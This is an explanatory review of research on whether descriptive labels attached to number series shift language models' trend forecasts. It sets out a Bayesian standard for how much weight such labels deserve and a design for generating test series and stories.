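# Do cover stories bias language models when they extrapolate numeric trends?

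## What a cover story is and how a language model continues a series

A cover story is a description of what a series of numbers measures, where the numbers come from, and what the variables are called. People who ask a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) for a forecast usually supply one, even if it is only a column heading. The questions are whether this description changes how the model continues the series, how large the change is, and when it is a mistake.

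A prompt could present the numbers 60, 62, 65, 67, 70, 72, 75, 77, 80, 82 as a company's monthly sales in thousands of units, or as a patient's weight in kilograms at ten monthly visits. It could also use a neutral story, which names no domain, such as "values of a quantity at steps 1 to 10". A straight line fitted by least squares reaches 84.7 at step 11 and 107 at step 20 in all three cases, because the calculation uses only the numbers. A person would probably treat the cases differently. Sales may well grow for another ten months, but a patient who has gained 22 kilograms is unlikely to gain 25 more at the same pace. A language model's forecasts might also differ between the descriptions, and the difference could be sensible or a mistake.

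### Numbers as text

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Training on a vast body of writing sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed while people use it. Even so, a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Forecasting by prompt depends on this ability, which researchers call in-context learning.

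A language model receives a number series as text, like the rest of the prompt, and how the software splits that text into tokens matters. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, split the number 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could change the whole split. Meta's first Llama models gave each digit its own token. In the later Llama 3.1, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token.

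The story and the data form one sequence of tokens, and each digit of the forecast depends on all the earlier tokens, including both "kilograms" and 82. The fitted line gives a data-only forecast, one based on the numbers alone. A language model has no built-in separation between words and numbers, so the words can introduce a semantic prior, an expectation learned in training and based on what the words mean.

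In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues had a language model invent about 10,000 small prediction problems with named quantities, such as predicting weight from calories consumed, and then fill in the values. About 75% of the resulting relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and the linear ones mostly sloped upward. These results show the relationships a model produces from names alone. The model had no observed series to continue, so the study doesn't show how much the names would influence it if it also had ten actual observations.

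Extrapolation means predicting beyond the range of the observed data, as with step 11 above. Interpolation, which is usually easier, means filling in values between observed points. Much of the research on language models and numbers tests interpolation, so its results only partly apply to extrapolating trends.

### Continuing a series that has no story

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) is the standard starting point. Its method, LLMTime, prompts the model with only the numbers, without a description or a question. LLMTime rescales the series, drops the decimal points, separates the time steps with commas and, for GPT-3, puts a space between digits so that each becomes its own token. The model then continues the string token by token. LLMTime samples twenty continuations and uses the median at each time step as the forecast.

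LLMTime, running on GPT-3 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, came first or second in mean absolute error on each of three benchmark collections, against methods fitted to the data. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to two tendencies that models learn from text, repeating sequences and favoring simple rules. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, repetition makes 1.0 a likely next value. Continuing 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 requires only adding 1.4 to the last value (x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + c), and continuing an exponential trend requires only multiplying by a constant (x<sub>t+1</sub> = c·x<sub>t</sub>). GPT-3 had more difficulty with exponential growth and with combinations of patterns, such as a cycle on top of a trend.

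The same experiments included an early comparison between bare digits and words. PromptCast, an older method that phrases the forecast as an English question naming the dataset, did clearly worse than LLMTime with the same models. But PromptCast also lacked the digit spacing and rescaling, so the comparison doesn't show that the wording caused the gap.

Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from training on language. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that removing or replacing the language model in several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged. This bears on whether a language model is worth including in such systems, but it does not settle what a model does when a user simply types in a series.

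*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of a small model as it continues a number series. In the test sequences, the steps from one number to the next looked random at first and then repeated in the same order, although no number ever recurred. To continue such a sequence correctly, the model has to find the earlier step and add it to the latest number. Llama 3.1-8B missed by 4.3 on average, only slightly better than the error of about 5 it would get by repeating the last number. An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers took 100 sequences that the model had continued exactly and copied internal activity from those runs into a run on the flat sequence 100, 100, 100 and so on. When they copied the activity at the position that held the relevant step, the model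 became markedly more likely to answer 100 plus that step. So at least some of the time, the model does arithmetic on differences when the series has no cover story.

### How close the forecasts come to a statistical ideal

A more systematic test needs functions for which the best possible prediction is known. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions. A Gaussian process's kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, determines how smooth the functions tend to be. The squared exponential kernel produces very smooth curves, and the Matérn ½ kernel produces jagged ones. Someone who knows the kernel can calculate the best possible prediction from any set of examples.

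Akata and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was "a number predictor" and listed between 0 and 49 pairs labelled X and Y, followed by a new X. This is close to a neutral cover story. They compared the model's average error with that of Gaussian-process regression with the right kernel, which was the practical floor, and that of a crude rule that copies the Y of the nearest X seen so far, which was the ceiling.

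For Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, errors fell as the number of examples grew, generally approaching the floor and staying well below the ceiling. The two larger models performed about equally well, and better than the smallest. Other families were weaker. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter one occasionally beat the copying rule, and the Mistral models did very poorly. Since only some models are good at in-context regression, anyone testing a cover story should first check that the chosen model can do the task without one.

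Akata and colleagues also asked what kind of function the models' predictions presuppose. For each prediction ŷ they computed how probable it was under a Gaussian process that had seen the same examples. If that process predicts a mean μ with variance σ², the score is

log p(ŷ) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (ŷ − μ)² / (2σ²).

For functions of one input, every Qwen-3 model's predictions scored best on average under the jagged Matérn ½ kernel and worst under the smooth kernel, even when the true functions were smooth. Taken at face value, this result means that the models lean towards rough, unpredictable functions, whereas people lean towards smooth ones.

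The learning curves are firmer evidence than the kernel comparison, because the scoring formula can favour rough kernels, as Akata and colleagues point out. A rough kernel produces broad predictive distributions, with a large σ², and a broad distribution penalises a miss only lightly. When they scored predictions from a smooth Gaussian process in the same way, those predictions were also more probable under the rough kernel. After a correction that adds a common extra variance, the language models' predictions fitted smoother kernels better in some cases, but a preference for functions that vary over short distances remained. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted these preferences, so they are not fixed.

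Neither half provides much evidence about trends, because the inputs were random draws between 0 and 29. A new random input falls outside the range of n earlier ones with probability 2/(n + 1). That is one in five after nine examples and one in 25 after 49, so nearly all the long-prompt results concern interpolation.

### Habits that show up without a story

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Qwen3-32B forty values from a simulated process, x<sub>t</sub> = ρx<sub>t−1</sub> + noise, and asked for the next two changes. When ρ is 0, the series is pure noise around zero, and the best forecast of the next value is always zero. The model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as the noise's standard deviation of 20. To summarise the pattern, Gao and colleagues regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions. A negative coefficient means that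 upward revisions tend to overshoot, and theirs ranged from −0.456 at ρ = 0 to −0.260 at ρ = 1. Random variation in the forecasts would also give a negative coefficient, so the result is stronger evidence that the model departs from the best forecast than that it chases trends.

How far ahead a model forecasts may also matter. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed human-like biases when forecasting such a process five steps ahead but not one step ahead. The one-step prompts also included more information about how the process evolves, so it is hard to separate the effect of distance from that of the extra information. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) also found that errors grow with the number of steps ahead, using simulated physical systems and no words.

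Models' answers can follow a pattern even when they are given little or no data. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked models for values of an unknown function without showing them any points. The answers could still form a straight line or steadily rise or fall, and the patterns differed from model to model.

Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, found something similar when models described series in words. They showed five models the first five terms of 724 number series and asked them to describe the pattern in one sentence. All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. For series of random numbers, an average of only 26.8% of answers were acceptable, meaning that they gave a valid rule or said the series was random. Most of the other answers gave a rule that did not fit the numbers. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that also served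 as the judge, rejected 48 of its own 100 answers on the random series.

The prompt's wording partly explains this result, because the phrase "the regularity" implied that there was one. When Ishikawa and colleagues added that the model could answer that the series was random, the average rose to 78.0%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed near 30%. The task was also to explain a series rather than forecast it, and a model may describe a false rule without using it to predict. Still, a model that readily finds order in five random numbers may do the same with a noisy trend, even when it hasn't been told what the numbers represent.

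Measuring a cover story's effect therefore requires comparing a model's forecasts for the same numbers under different descriptions. The distance between a forecast and a fitted line mixes the story's effect with the model's ordinary way of continuing such numbers. Suppose a model reads the sales version of the opening series and forecasts 88 for step 11, where the fitted line gives 84.7. If it also forecasts 88 under the neutral story, the word "sales" added nothing, and the gap of 3.3 reflects how the model ordinarily continues the series. If it forecasts 83 under the neutral story, "sales" added 5, which is more than the gap from the line.

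### Labels, claims and instructions

The words in a prompt can label a series, make a factual claim about it, or give an instruction. For the patient's weight, "weight in kilograms at monthly visits" is a label, which identifies the quantity but doesn't specify how it will change. "The patient starts a weight-loss drug after visit 10" is a factual claim that bears on future values. "Assume that the increase slows down" is an instruction. All three could pull the forecast for step 20 below 107, but for different reasons. A forecaster who believes the claim should use it, while one given the instruction lowers the forecast only to comply. With the label, any change has to come from what the model associates with patients and weight.

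Lei and Cooper's experiments show that a claim about a function can strongly affect a model's predictions. They kept a few observed points fixed and changed one sentence, which said either that the type of function was unknown or that it was of a particular type. True statements moved the models' predictions towards the right kind of curve, while false ones made them worse than no statement at all. An irrelevant warning about colour, texture and smell in descriptions of food left predictions close to those from the plain prompt when the model answered for one point at a time, so the extra text alone did not cause the changes. But these results concern asserted facts introduced by the word "IMPORTANT" in capitals, and a model that responds to such a sentence might not respond to a column heading.

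By contrast, Ishikawa and colleagues added a sentence permitting the answer "random". This instruction about which replies are acceptable changed the results a great deal, although it gave no information about where the numbers came from.

Whether cover stories bias forecasts is mainly a question about labels, such as "monthly sales". Text that conflicts with the numbers, such as a news report of a coming slump, usually contains a claim, which a forecast may rightly reflect. It is easy to add a claim to a label by accident. For example, "monthly sales before the factory closed" adds the information that the factory later closed.

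## Deciding when a story's influence counts as bias

Different descriptions of the same series can justify different forecasts. Suppose the numbers are a boy's height at regular check-ups until he is twelve and a half. In *A Mixed-Longitudinal Study of Height Velocity of Greek Schoolchildren*, boys grew fastest at 12.6, at 7.82 cm a year, and by less than 1 cm a year after 17. Growing at the peak rate until 17 would add another 34 cm, but the boys in the study gained only 18.3 cm on average between the peak and their near-final height. The slowdown does not show in the measurements up to twelve and a half. A forecaster who knows that they are a child's heights should predict it anyway, but one who is told only that they are "values of a quantity" has no reason to.

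General knowledge of this kind also improves forecasts in economics. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) tried to judge which way each of 126 economic and demographic series naturally tends to move. Product sales, for example, tend to grow, while firms keep inventories from getting too high or too low. In 20 of the series, the recent trend ran against this tendency. For those, they compared Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends the recent trend, with a flat forecast that repeats the last value. Six years ahead, the median error was 19.9% for Holt's method and 11.9% for the flat forecast. On four other datasets, ignoring contrary trends cut errors by about 17% at short range and 43% at long range. But forecasts that used this knowledge were slightly less accurate for 25 series whose tendency was unclear, so even a true label can deserve almost no weight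 if it implies little about direction.

### True, false and irrelevant stories

When the story is true and informative, a good forecaster combines it with the data. If the data are a boy's heights during a growth spurt, extending the trend to adulthood would be a mistake because it ignores the story. Predicting his adult height from an average growth chart would also be a mistake if his measurements show that he is unusually tall.

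An experimenter can also attach a false story. For example, the numbers might come from a random-number generator set to rise by about 2 a step, but be labeled "weekly weight of a person on a diet". A forecaster who sees only the prompt has the same information as if the story were true, so the right forecast is the same. That forecast will usually miss because the experimenter supplied a false story, so a larger error than the fitted line's is not evidence of bias. The mistake would be to keep trusting the story after the numbers have made it implausible, for instance by still predicting weight loss after forty weeks of steady gain.

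In a third case, the prompt says that the description is arbitrary or tells the model to ignore it, so the story should have no effect. If the prompt says "We chose the variable names at random" and this is true, the names carry no information about the slope, and any effect they have is a reasoning error. An instruction such as "Ignore what the series measures" can apply even to a true and useful description, and any effect that remains is a failure to do what the user asked.

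Asking for a forecast that leaves out useful knowledge resembles a well-developed rule in forensic science. According to the US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a fingerprint examiner should disregard a suspect's confession, even though a confession makes it more likely that the prints are the suspect's. The examiner's task is to judge the prints, and police, prosecutors and jurors weigh the confession separately. A technical appendix defines relevance using conditional probabilities. Let E be the features of the prints and P the proposition that the suspect left them. Relevant information helps the examiner judge p(E|P), the probability of those features if P is true, or the corresponding probability if P is false. The surface that a print came from can be relevant, because a curved surface distorts prints.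 A confession changes the probability of P but not p(E|P).

The same test applies to the words that accompany a series. "The scale read 2 kg too high from visit 6 onwards" helps a forecaster interpret the numbers, so even a user who wants no story in the forecast would want that correction. "A patient's weight" mainly affects which slopes a forecaster would expect before seeing any measurements, and such a user wants that knowledge left out.

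### How much weight a story deserves

When the story is relevant, Bayesian statistics can be used to work out how far it should move the forecast. Each source of information is weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. *Single Parameter Inference*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the rule with a man who scores 120 on an IQ test. The test's standard deviation is 10. Before the test, the best guess at his true IQ was 100, with a standard deviation of 15. The best estimate after the test is 113.8, which is closer to the score than to the guess because the test is more precise.

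For a trend, let b be the slope that fits the data and s its standard error. The story suggests a slope m, and the standard deviation t expresses how uncertain that suggestion is. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, then

best slope = w·m + (1 − w)·b, where w = s² / (s² + t²).

Here w is the prior weight, the share of the answer that comes from the expectation the story raises. It is high when the data are few or noisy (large s) and low when the story is vague (large t).

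Suppose ten points at steps 1 to 10 have a mean of 100, an observed slope of +2 and noise with a standard deviation of 4. A contrary cover story suggests a slope of −1 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the observed slope, s, is the noise's standard deviation divided by the square root of Σ(x − x̄)², the sum of the steps' squared distances from their average. That sum is 82.5 here, so s = 4/√82.5 = 0.44. Since s² = 0.194, the story's slope gets a weight of w = 0.194/(0.194 + 1) = 0.16, and the best slope is 1.51. Step 15 is 9.5 steps past the middle of the series, so the best forecast there is 114.4, compared with 119 from the data alone.

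For n evenly spaced points the sum is (n³ − n)/12, so precision grows quickly with the length of the series. If the slope, the noise and the story stay the same, the story soon stops mattering:

| Points | Standard error s | Prior weight w | Best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.93 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 1.99 |

By this standard, a story biases a forecast when its weight exceeds w. If a model forecasts 108 for step 15 in the example, its slope is 0.84 and its prior weight is (2 − 0.84)/3 = 0.39, more than twice w. It is also bias if the weight does not fall as data accumulate, such as when it is still 0.39 with 40 points, or if the model gives any weight to a story that the prompt has declared irrelevant. A weight below w is a different mistake, in which the model neglects useful knowledge.

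### Objections to the standard

The formula uses the model's own prior without testing whether it is accurate. A tester can estimate m and t by asking for forecasts from the story without any data, but this only measures the prior. Suppose a model's prior is tightly centred on a slope of −1, with t = 0.1. Then w is 0.95, and the best slope after ten rising points is −0.85. The model would predict a fall and still pass the test. To catch this error, the tester has to compare the model's prior with how real series of that kind behave.

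The use of a normal distribution is also open to question. Under the formula, w does not depend on how far apart m and b are, so the more a story conflicts with the data, the further it shifts the slope. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) calls the result an "undesirable compromise" because it can be inconsistent with both sources. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of work on heavier-tailed alternatives, which give extreme values more probability.

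If the story's prior is a Student distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale as the normal prior, the best slope in the worked example rises from 1.51 to 1.77. If the observed slope were +8, the normal prior would pull it down by 1.46, but the Student prior by only 0.10. A model that ignores a story strongly contradicted by the data may therefore be reasoning well, even though it gives the story less weight than the formula does. However, Gagnon shows that despite its heavier tails, a Student prior is still ineffective at resolving conflict when it is extremely narrow, as with the overconfident model above.

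When the story and the data conflict, Gagnon favours the data, assuming that the statistical model is correct. Armstrong and Collopy instead discard the trend. The formula's s covers only the noise around a fixed line, but real trends can bend. If the future slope may differ from the past one by a standard deviation of d, the weight becomes w = (s² + d²)/(s² + d² + t²). With d = 1, the story's weight should be 0.54 in the worked example and 0.50 with 40 points. More data may not make a trend more likely to continue. Extra years of measurements from a growing child, for example, do not make the growth more likely to last. So a weight that stays high as data accumulate is a sign of bias only if the trend is stable.

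Forecasters rarely know the noise either. If the figure of 4 is an estimate from the scatter of the ten points, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.7 to 7.7. As the standard deviation rises across that range, w rises from 0.08 to 0.42 and the best forecast for step 15 falls from 117 to 107. The forecast of 108 that looked biased above would then be defensible, so a single forecast from ten noisy points is rarely enough to prove bias.

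Some users want the data-only answer even if it is not the best forecast. A sales manager, for example, may plan to adjust a model's forecast for what she knows about the market. If the model has already allowed for the market, she will count the same knowledge twice, so even a weight of 0.16 is too much for her. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, call their Bayesian reference "a diagnostic, not a claim of optimality". The slope formula calls for the same caution, because it gives the weight that a particular prior would justify, whether or not the user wants that prior in the forecast.

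### Whether models weight evidence by its reliability

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested whether the weight models give to a prior moves in the right direction. Their benchmark, BayesBench, draws on research on human perception. Nine models located a marker on a line, compared the lengths of two lines, judged the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and estimated from a transcript how long a conversation had lasted. They did the first three tasks from text, an image or both. People's answers in these tasks drift towards the middle of the values they have seen, as if they were averaging each new stimulus with a prior. The researchers estimated each model's prior weight by fitting a precision-weighted average of this kind to its answers.

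They then made five changes that should each raise that weight. Two blurred the images, which made the current stimulus less reliable. In the other three, they told the model that the observations were noisy, gave it an accurate range of recent values, or lengthened its record of earlier trials. For each change, a model scored +1 if its prior weight rose or stayed the same, −1 if it fell, and 0 if the model relied almost entirely on the prior. Totals across the three tasks with images could run from −15 to 15. All nine totals were positive, ranging from 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 10.9 for Llama-4 Maverick and 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini. But the score ignores how much the weight moved, so a model that raised its weight from 0.10 to 0.11 when it should have reached 0.50 would still score +1.

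The tests that combined text with images do help in judging the size of an influence, and the models differed on them. When GPT-5 Mini judged distances in the maze, its error was about 1% of a constant guess's error from text and 20% from images. It should therefore have almost ignored the image when given both, but the image still affected its answers. Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, was more accurate than the precision-weighted average.

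Ma, Wang and Fountas also gave the models a wrong range of recent values, and errors grew. The wrong range resembles a false cover story, so the larger errors show that the models used it, but not that using it was a mistake. BayesBench tests single magnitudes, with priors that come from numbers in the prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about how a phrase such as "a child's height" affects a trend. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by fitting a Bayesian observer to numeric predictions. In the fitted observer, the names lose weight as contradicting examples accumulate, a pattern consistent with updating in four of five models.

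Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses to measure the weights directly. They gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 tosses and then 16 new ones. They used the change in each model's estimates to work out how many new tosses the old ones were worth. The right answer is 64. The old tosses counted as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing before they answered, they wrote out the counts, and the old tosses were then worth 58 to 67.

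The wording of the question also changed the weights. The totals from 64 tosses were worth 9 tosses when Qwen3.5-397B was asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when it was asked how likely the next toss was to be heads. A model may therefore have no single prior weight. A tester who words the questions about the prior and the forecast differently could find a discrepancy that the story didn't cause.

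In these experiments, models weighed old data against new data. In a variation closer to a cover story, a source with a stated record of accuracy reported the coin's rate of heads. When asked for the expected number of heads, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the reported rate after 16 tosses, while five other models gave the report as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses, depending on the model. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the report for the source's unreliability and dropped it once the tosses contradicted it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, similarly found that models respond to true evidence much as Bayesian theory requires, but do not do so consistently with other types of evidence.

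Models can also give new data too much weight. Akke and colleagues had five leading models choose chemistry and biology experiments in rounds. The prompts gave the real names of the ingredients, generic labels with chemical descriptions, or bare codes. Prior knowledge was worth about one extra batch of results on average, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, and it sometimes did harm. With all three kinds of prompt, the models overreacted to new results. The test for overreaction assumes that a rational forecaster's current belief does not predict the direction of its next revision. If high beliefs regularly fall and low ones regularly rise, the forecaster is overreacting.

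Measurement noise can produce the same pattern. If a noisy reading puts a model's belief at 0.6 when it is really 0.5, an accurate second reading looks like a downward revision of 0.1. Over many readings, such errors would make even a perfectly rational model seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. A tester who estimates a model's prior from a few variable answers needs a similar correction, or the story will seem to lose its influence faster than it does.

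## Building the series and the stories

Psychologists have attached different names to the same numbers since at least 1980. Their experiments provide most of the method for testing a language model and show that a misleading name does not always make people's judgments worse.

### What names do to people's predictions

In a cue-learning experiment, participants see one or more numbers (the cues), predict another number that depends on them, and usually learn the right answer before the next trial. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarizes two such experiments that Sniezek published in 1986. Sniezek gave the variables names that suggested their real relationship, names that suggested a different one, meaningful names that implied no particular relationship, or abstract names. In the experiment with 60 undergraduates, the names suggested which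 of two cues was the better predictor. In the other, with 89, they suggested whether the predicted number rose or fell as a single cue increased, which is more like the direction of a trend.

Participants learned the relationship better when the names fitted the numbers than when the names were misleading or abstract. But in the experiment on direction, even misleading names worked better than abstract ones. Sniezek proposed that meaningful names leave people with fewer rules to try, and that people reinterpret a name that doesn't fit. Feedback probably matters here, because a participant who keeps learning that the number went up can drop the idea that it should go down. A forecaster who continues a series of ten numbers gets no feedback.

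Holzworth also describes a 1980 experiment by Koele, in which 60 students learned curved relationships. Students who saw meaningful names made more consistent predictions, but their predictions showed no better knowledge of the relationships. When Koele questioned the students afterwards, however, this group knew more about the relationships than the others did. People may therefore be able to explain things they don't use when predicting, which is a reason to score a model's forecasts and not its comments on the series.

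Names can also add knowledge that isn't in the numbers. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a single observed value. For example, they asked for the total reign of a pharaoh who had ruled for 11 years so far, and the total time on hold for a caller who had already waited 3 minutes. The observed values were the same for reigns and waits (1, 3, 7, 11 and 23), but the predictions followed different rules.

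The researchers compared the answers with a Bayesian calculation. Let T be the total and t the value so far. If an observer is equally likely to come across the reign or the wait at any point, the probability of seeing a particular t is 1/T. Multiplying this by the prior probability of T gives an updated distribution, whose median is the best guess. Real reign lengths roughly follow a distribution proportional to T·e<sup>−T/β</sup>. The 1/T cancels the T, which leaves a median of t + β ln 2, so the forecaster should add the same number of years however long the pharaoh has ruled. For waiting times, a distribution proportional to T<sup>−γ</sup> with γ = 2.43 fitted the students' answers best. Its updated median is 2<sup>1/γ</sup>·t, or 1.33 times the wait so far.

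Historical records give β = 9.34 for reigns, which adds 6.5 years to the reign so far, but the students predicted more than that. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, without giving them a value to start from. The median answer of 30 years corresponds to β = 17.9, which adds 12.4 years and closely matches the predictions. With this β, a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years should rule for 23 in all, while a caller who has waited 11 minutes should wait for 15 in all. Asking without a starting value showed that the students had reasoned well from a mistaken belief about how long pharaohs reigned.

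For five of the eight topics analyzed, including life spans and the running times of movies, the students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the best ones based on real statistics. However, each student answered only one question per topic, and a median can be accurate even if most of the individual answers are not. The students were also given only one number for each prediction, so the experiment shows that descriptions can guide predictions sensibly, but not how much they influence predictions when a trend is also visible.

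The closest experiment is the last of three in *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013). Each participant saw a graph of 50 points showing either a company's profits or its losses, and marked forecasts for the next eight points. The trend could be upward or downward, and straight, flattening or steepening, with little or much noise. Among the 965 people included in the analysis, forecasts averaged 0.36 pixels above the true trend line for profits and 2.10 pixels below it for losses. The gap was wider for forecasts further ahead.

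The gap of 2.46 pixels is small, less than half the 6 pixels by which the straight series rose or fell at every step. Its cause is also unclear. People may be optimistic, and so forecast high profits and low losses, or they may expect a company's managers to act when results get worse. Harvey and Reimers suggest repeating the experiment with something that nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions. If the gap remained, optimism would be the better explanation.

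How far data can override a belief seems to depend partly on how easy the data are to read. In *Consumer covariation judgments*, Pechmann and Ratneshwar (1992) found that people tasting orange juices relied on their prior beliefs about price and quality when the task made the juices hard to compare. But according to Vanhouche and van Osselaer (2009), Broniarczyk and Alba found in 1994 that the belief that price indicates quality could survive a large amount of unambiguous evidence. A test of language models therefore needs both clean and noisy series.

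Wright and Murphy (1984), in *The Utility of Theories in Intuitive Statistics*, compared people who had an expectation about the data with people who had none, using some datasets that contained outliers. Expectations biased judgments in the usual way, but people who had them, even incorrect ones, gave less weight to the outliers. A few series with one extreme value each would show whether stories help models in the same way. If a newspaper's subscribers number 97, 92, 1,030 and 97 thousand in successive periods, a typing error is the obvious explanation, but for an unnamed quantity, 1,030 could be a real spike.

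### Generating the series

A tester should generate new series instead of collecting real ones. The rule used to generate a series gives its expected continuation, and a model cannot have memorized numbers that did not exist when it was trained. The series should also form a crossed design, in which every direction appears with every shape, noise level and length. Otherwise a story might seem to influence falling series more, for example, only because those series were noisier.

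Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, used an early design of this type. They gave 350 MBA students 18 series, which combined three trends, three levels of randomness and two ways of presenting the graph. The trend and the presentation affected how far the students' forecasts differed from a fitted regression, but the randomness did not. Harvey and Reimers, by contrast, found that noise generally made people depart further from the trend. These differing results are a good reason to vary noise rather than assume its effect.

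For a language model, four shapes cover most of what users are likely to supply:

| Shape | Value at step x, before noise | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bx | The slope b is clear despite the noise |
| Saturating | a + c(1 − e<sup>−x/τ</sup>) | The series starts to level off before it ends |
| Exponential | a·e<sup>gx</sup> | The curve differs visibly from a straight line |
| Cyclical | a + bx + c·sin(2πx/P) | At least two full cycles of P steps appear |

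An exponential series can easily fail the check if its curve is too close to a straight line. A curve that rises from 91 to 109 over ten points stays within about 0.4 of the straight line between its ends. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 hides that gap, and by step 15 the curve is still only 1.5 above the line. If the curve instead doubles from 60 to 120, the largest gap within the series is about 5, and the gap at step 15 is 23. Only the steeper curve can show whether a story about, say, a spreading infection makes a model more likely to continue exponential growth.

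Falling series are essential because a forecaster may favor rises whatever the story. A language model invented mostly upward-sloping relationships for Jagadish and colleagues, and people have a similar tendency. Tumen and Boduroglu (2022), in *Judgmental Time Series Forecasting*, showed 120 people graphs of 12 points with no title or vertical-axis label. The trended series rose or fell by 0.4 a period, so the next value should have been about 2.6 units from the series average. People who saw line graphs forecast a value 3.0 units from the average for rising series and 2.0 units for falling ones. If the forecasts were above the average for rising series and below it for falling ones, both were about half a unit too high.

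The simplest way to make a fair pair is to reflect each rising series about its average. Harvey and Reimers did something similar when they flipped their rising curves about the middle of the plotting area. If the average is 100, every value y becomes 200 − y. The noise flips too, so the two series are equally hard to read. A model with an upward bias will forecast too high for both, while one that flattens trends will forecast too low for the rising series and too high for the falling one. However, reflecting an exponential rise produces a fall that gets steeper, so the gradual decay that people usually mean by an exponential fall needs its own series.

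The slope should vary as well. People in Harvey and Reimers's experiments flattened steep lines but made shallow ones steeper, so at some slope in between they would have seemed unbiased. Drawing b at random within each combination of the other factors keeps the result from depending on a single slope. The last point also matters because forecasters may give it extra weight. Tumen and Boduroglu put it 0.35 above the true line for half of their participants and 0.35 below it for the rest.

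A tester who varies the length of the series can keep either the slope or the total rise fixed, but not both. A slope of 2 per step raises a series by 18 over ten points but by 78 over forty. Keeping the slope fixed allows a direct comparison with the Bayesian prior weight, which falls quickly as points accumulate, but the longer series may reach values that don't suit the story. Keeping the total rise fixed avoids this problem but gives longer series a shallower slope, which is harder to detect at each step.

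Two directions, four shapes, two noise levels and three lengths (10, 20 and 40 points) make 48 combinations. With 20 random series for each combination and four stories for each series, this comes to 3,840 prompts before any repetition. Akata and colleagues used 200 random functions from each kernel to plot their models' learning curves. A test of stories can use fewer series because it compares forecasts for the same numbers under different stories, so differences between the series largely cancel out.

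### Writing and attaching the stories

Each series needs four stories. A supporting story suggests the direction or shape that the numbers show, and a contrary story suggests a different one. A neutral story names no domain, as with Sniezek's abstract names. An irrelevant story adds concrete detail unrelated to how the numbers will move, such as the color of the paper they are written on. If the irrelevant story shifts the forecasts as much as the contrary one does, the model is probably reacting to the extra words rather than their meaning.

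Whether a story is supporting or contrary depends on the series. For example, "Subscribers to a newspaper's digital edition" supports a rising series and is contrary to a falling one, while "Subscribers to a newspaper's print edition" does the reverse, at least for the past two decades. The tester should therefore pair every story with every series. If the digital story appeared only with rising numbers and the print story only with falling ones, the forecasts would differ mainly because the numbers differed.

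The contrary story reveals influence better than the supporting one. A story moves the forecast slope by w(m − b), where w is the prior weight, m is the slope the story suggests and b is the slope of the data. When a supporting story suggests exactly the slope in the data, m − b is zero and the forecast doesn't change, even if the model relies heavily on the story. A contrary story makes m − b large, so the change in the forecast shows w much more clearly. The supporting story is still useful because it can reveal other effects. For example, if a model raises its forecasts for any story about a business, both stories will produce forecasts above the neutral one.

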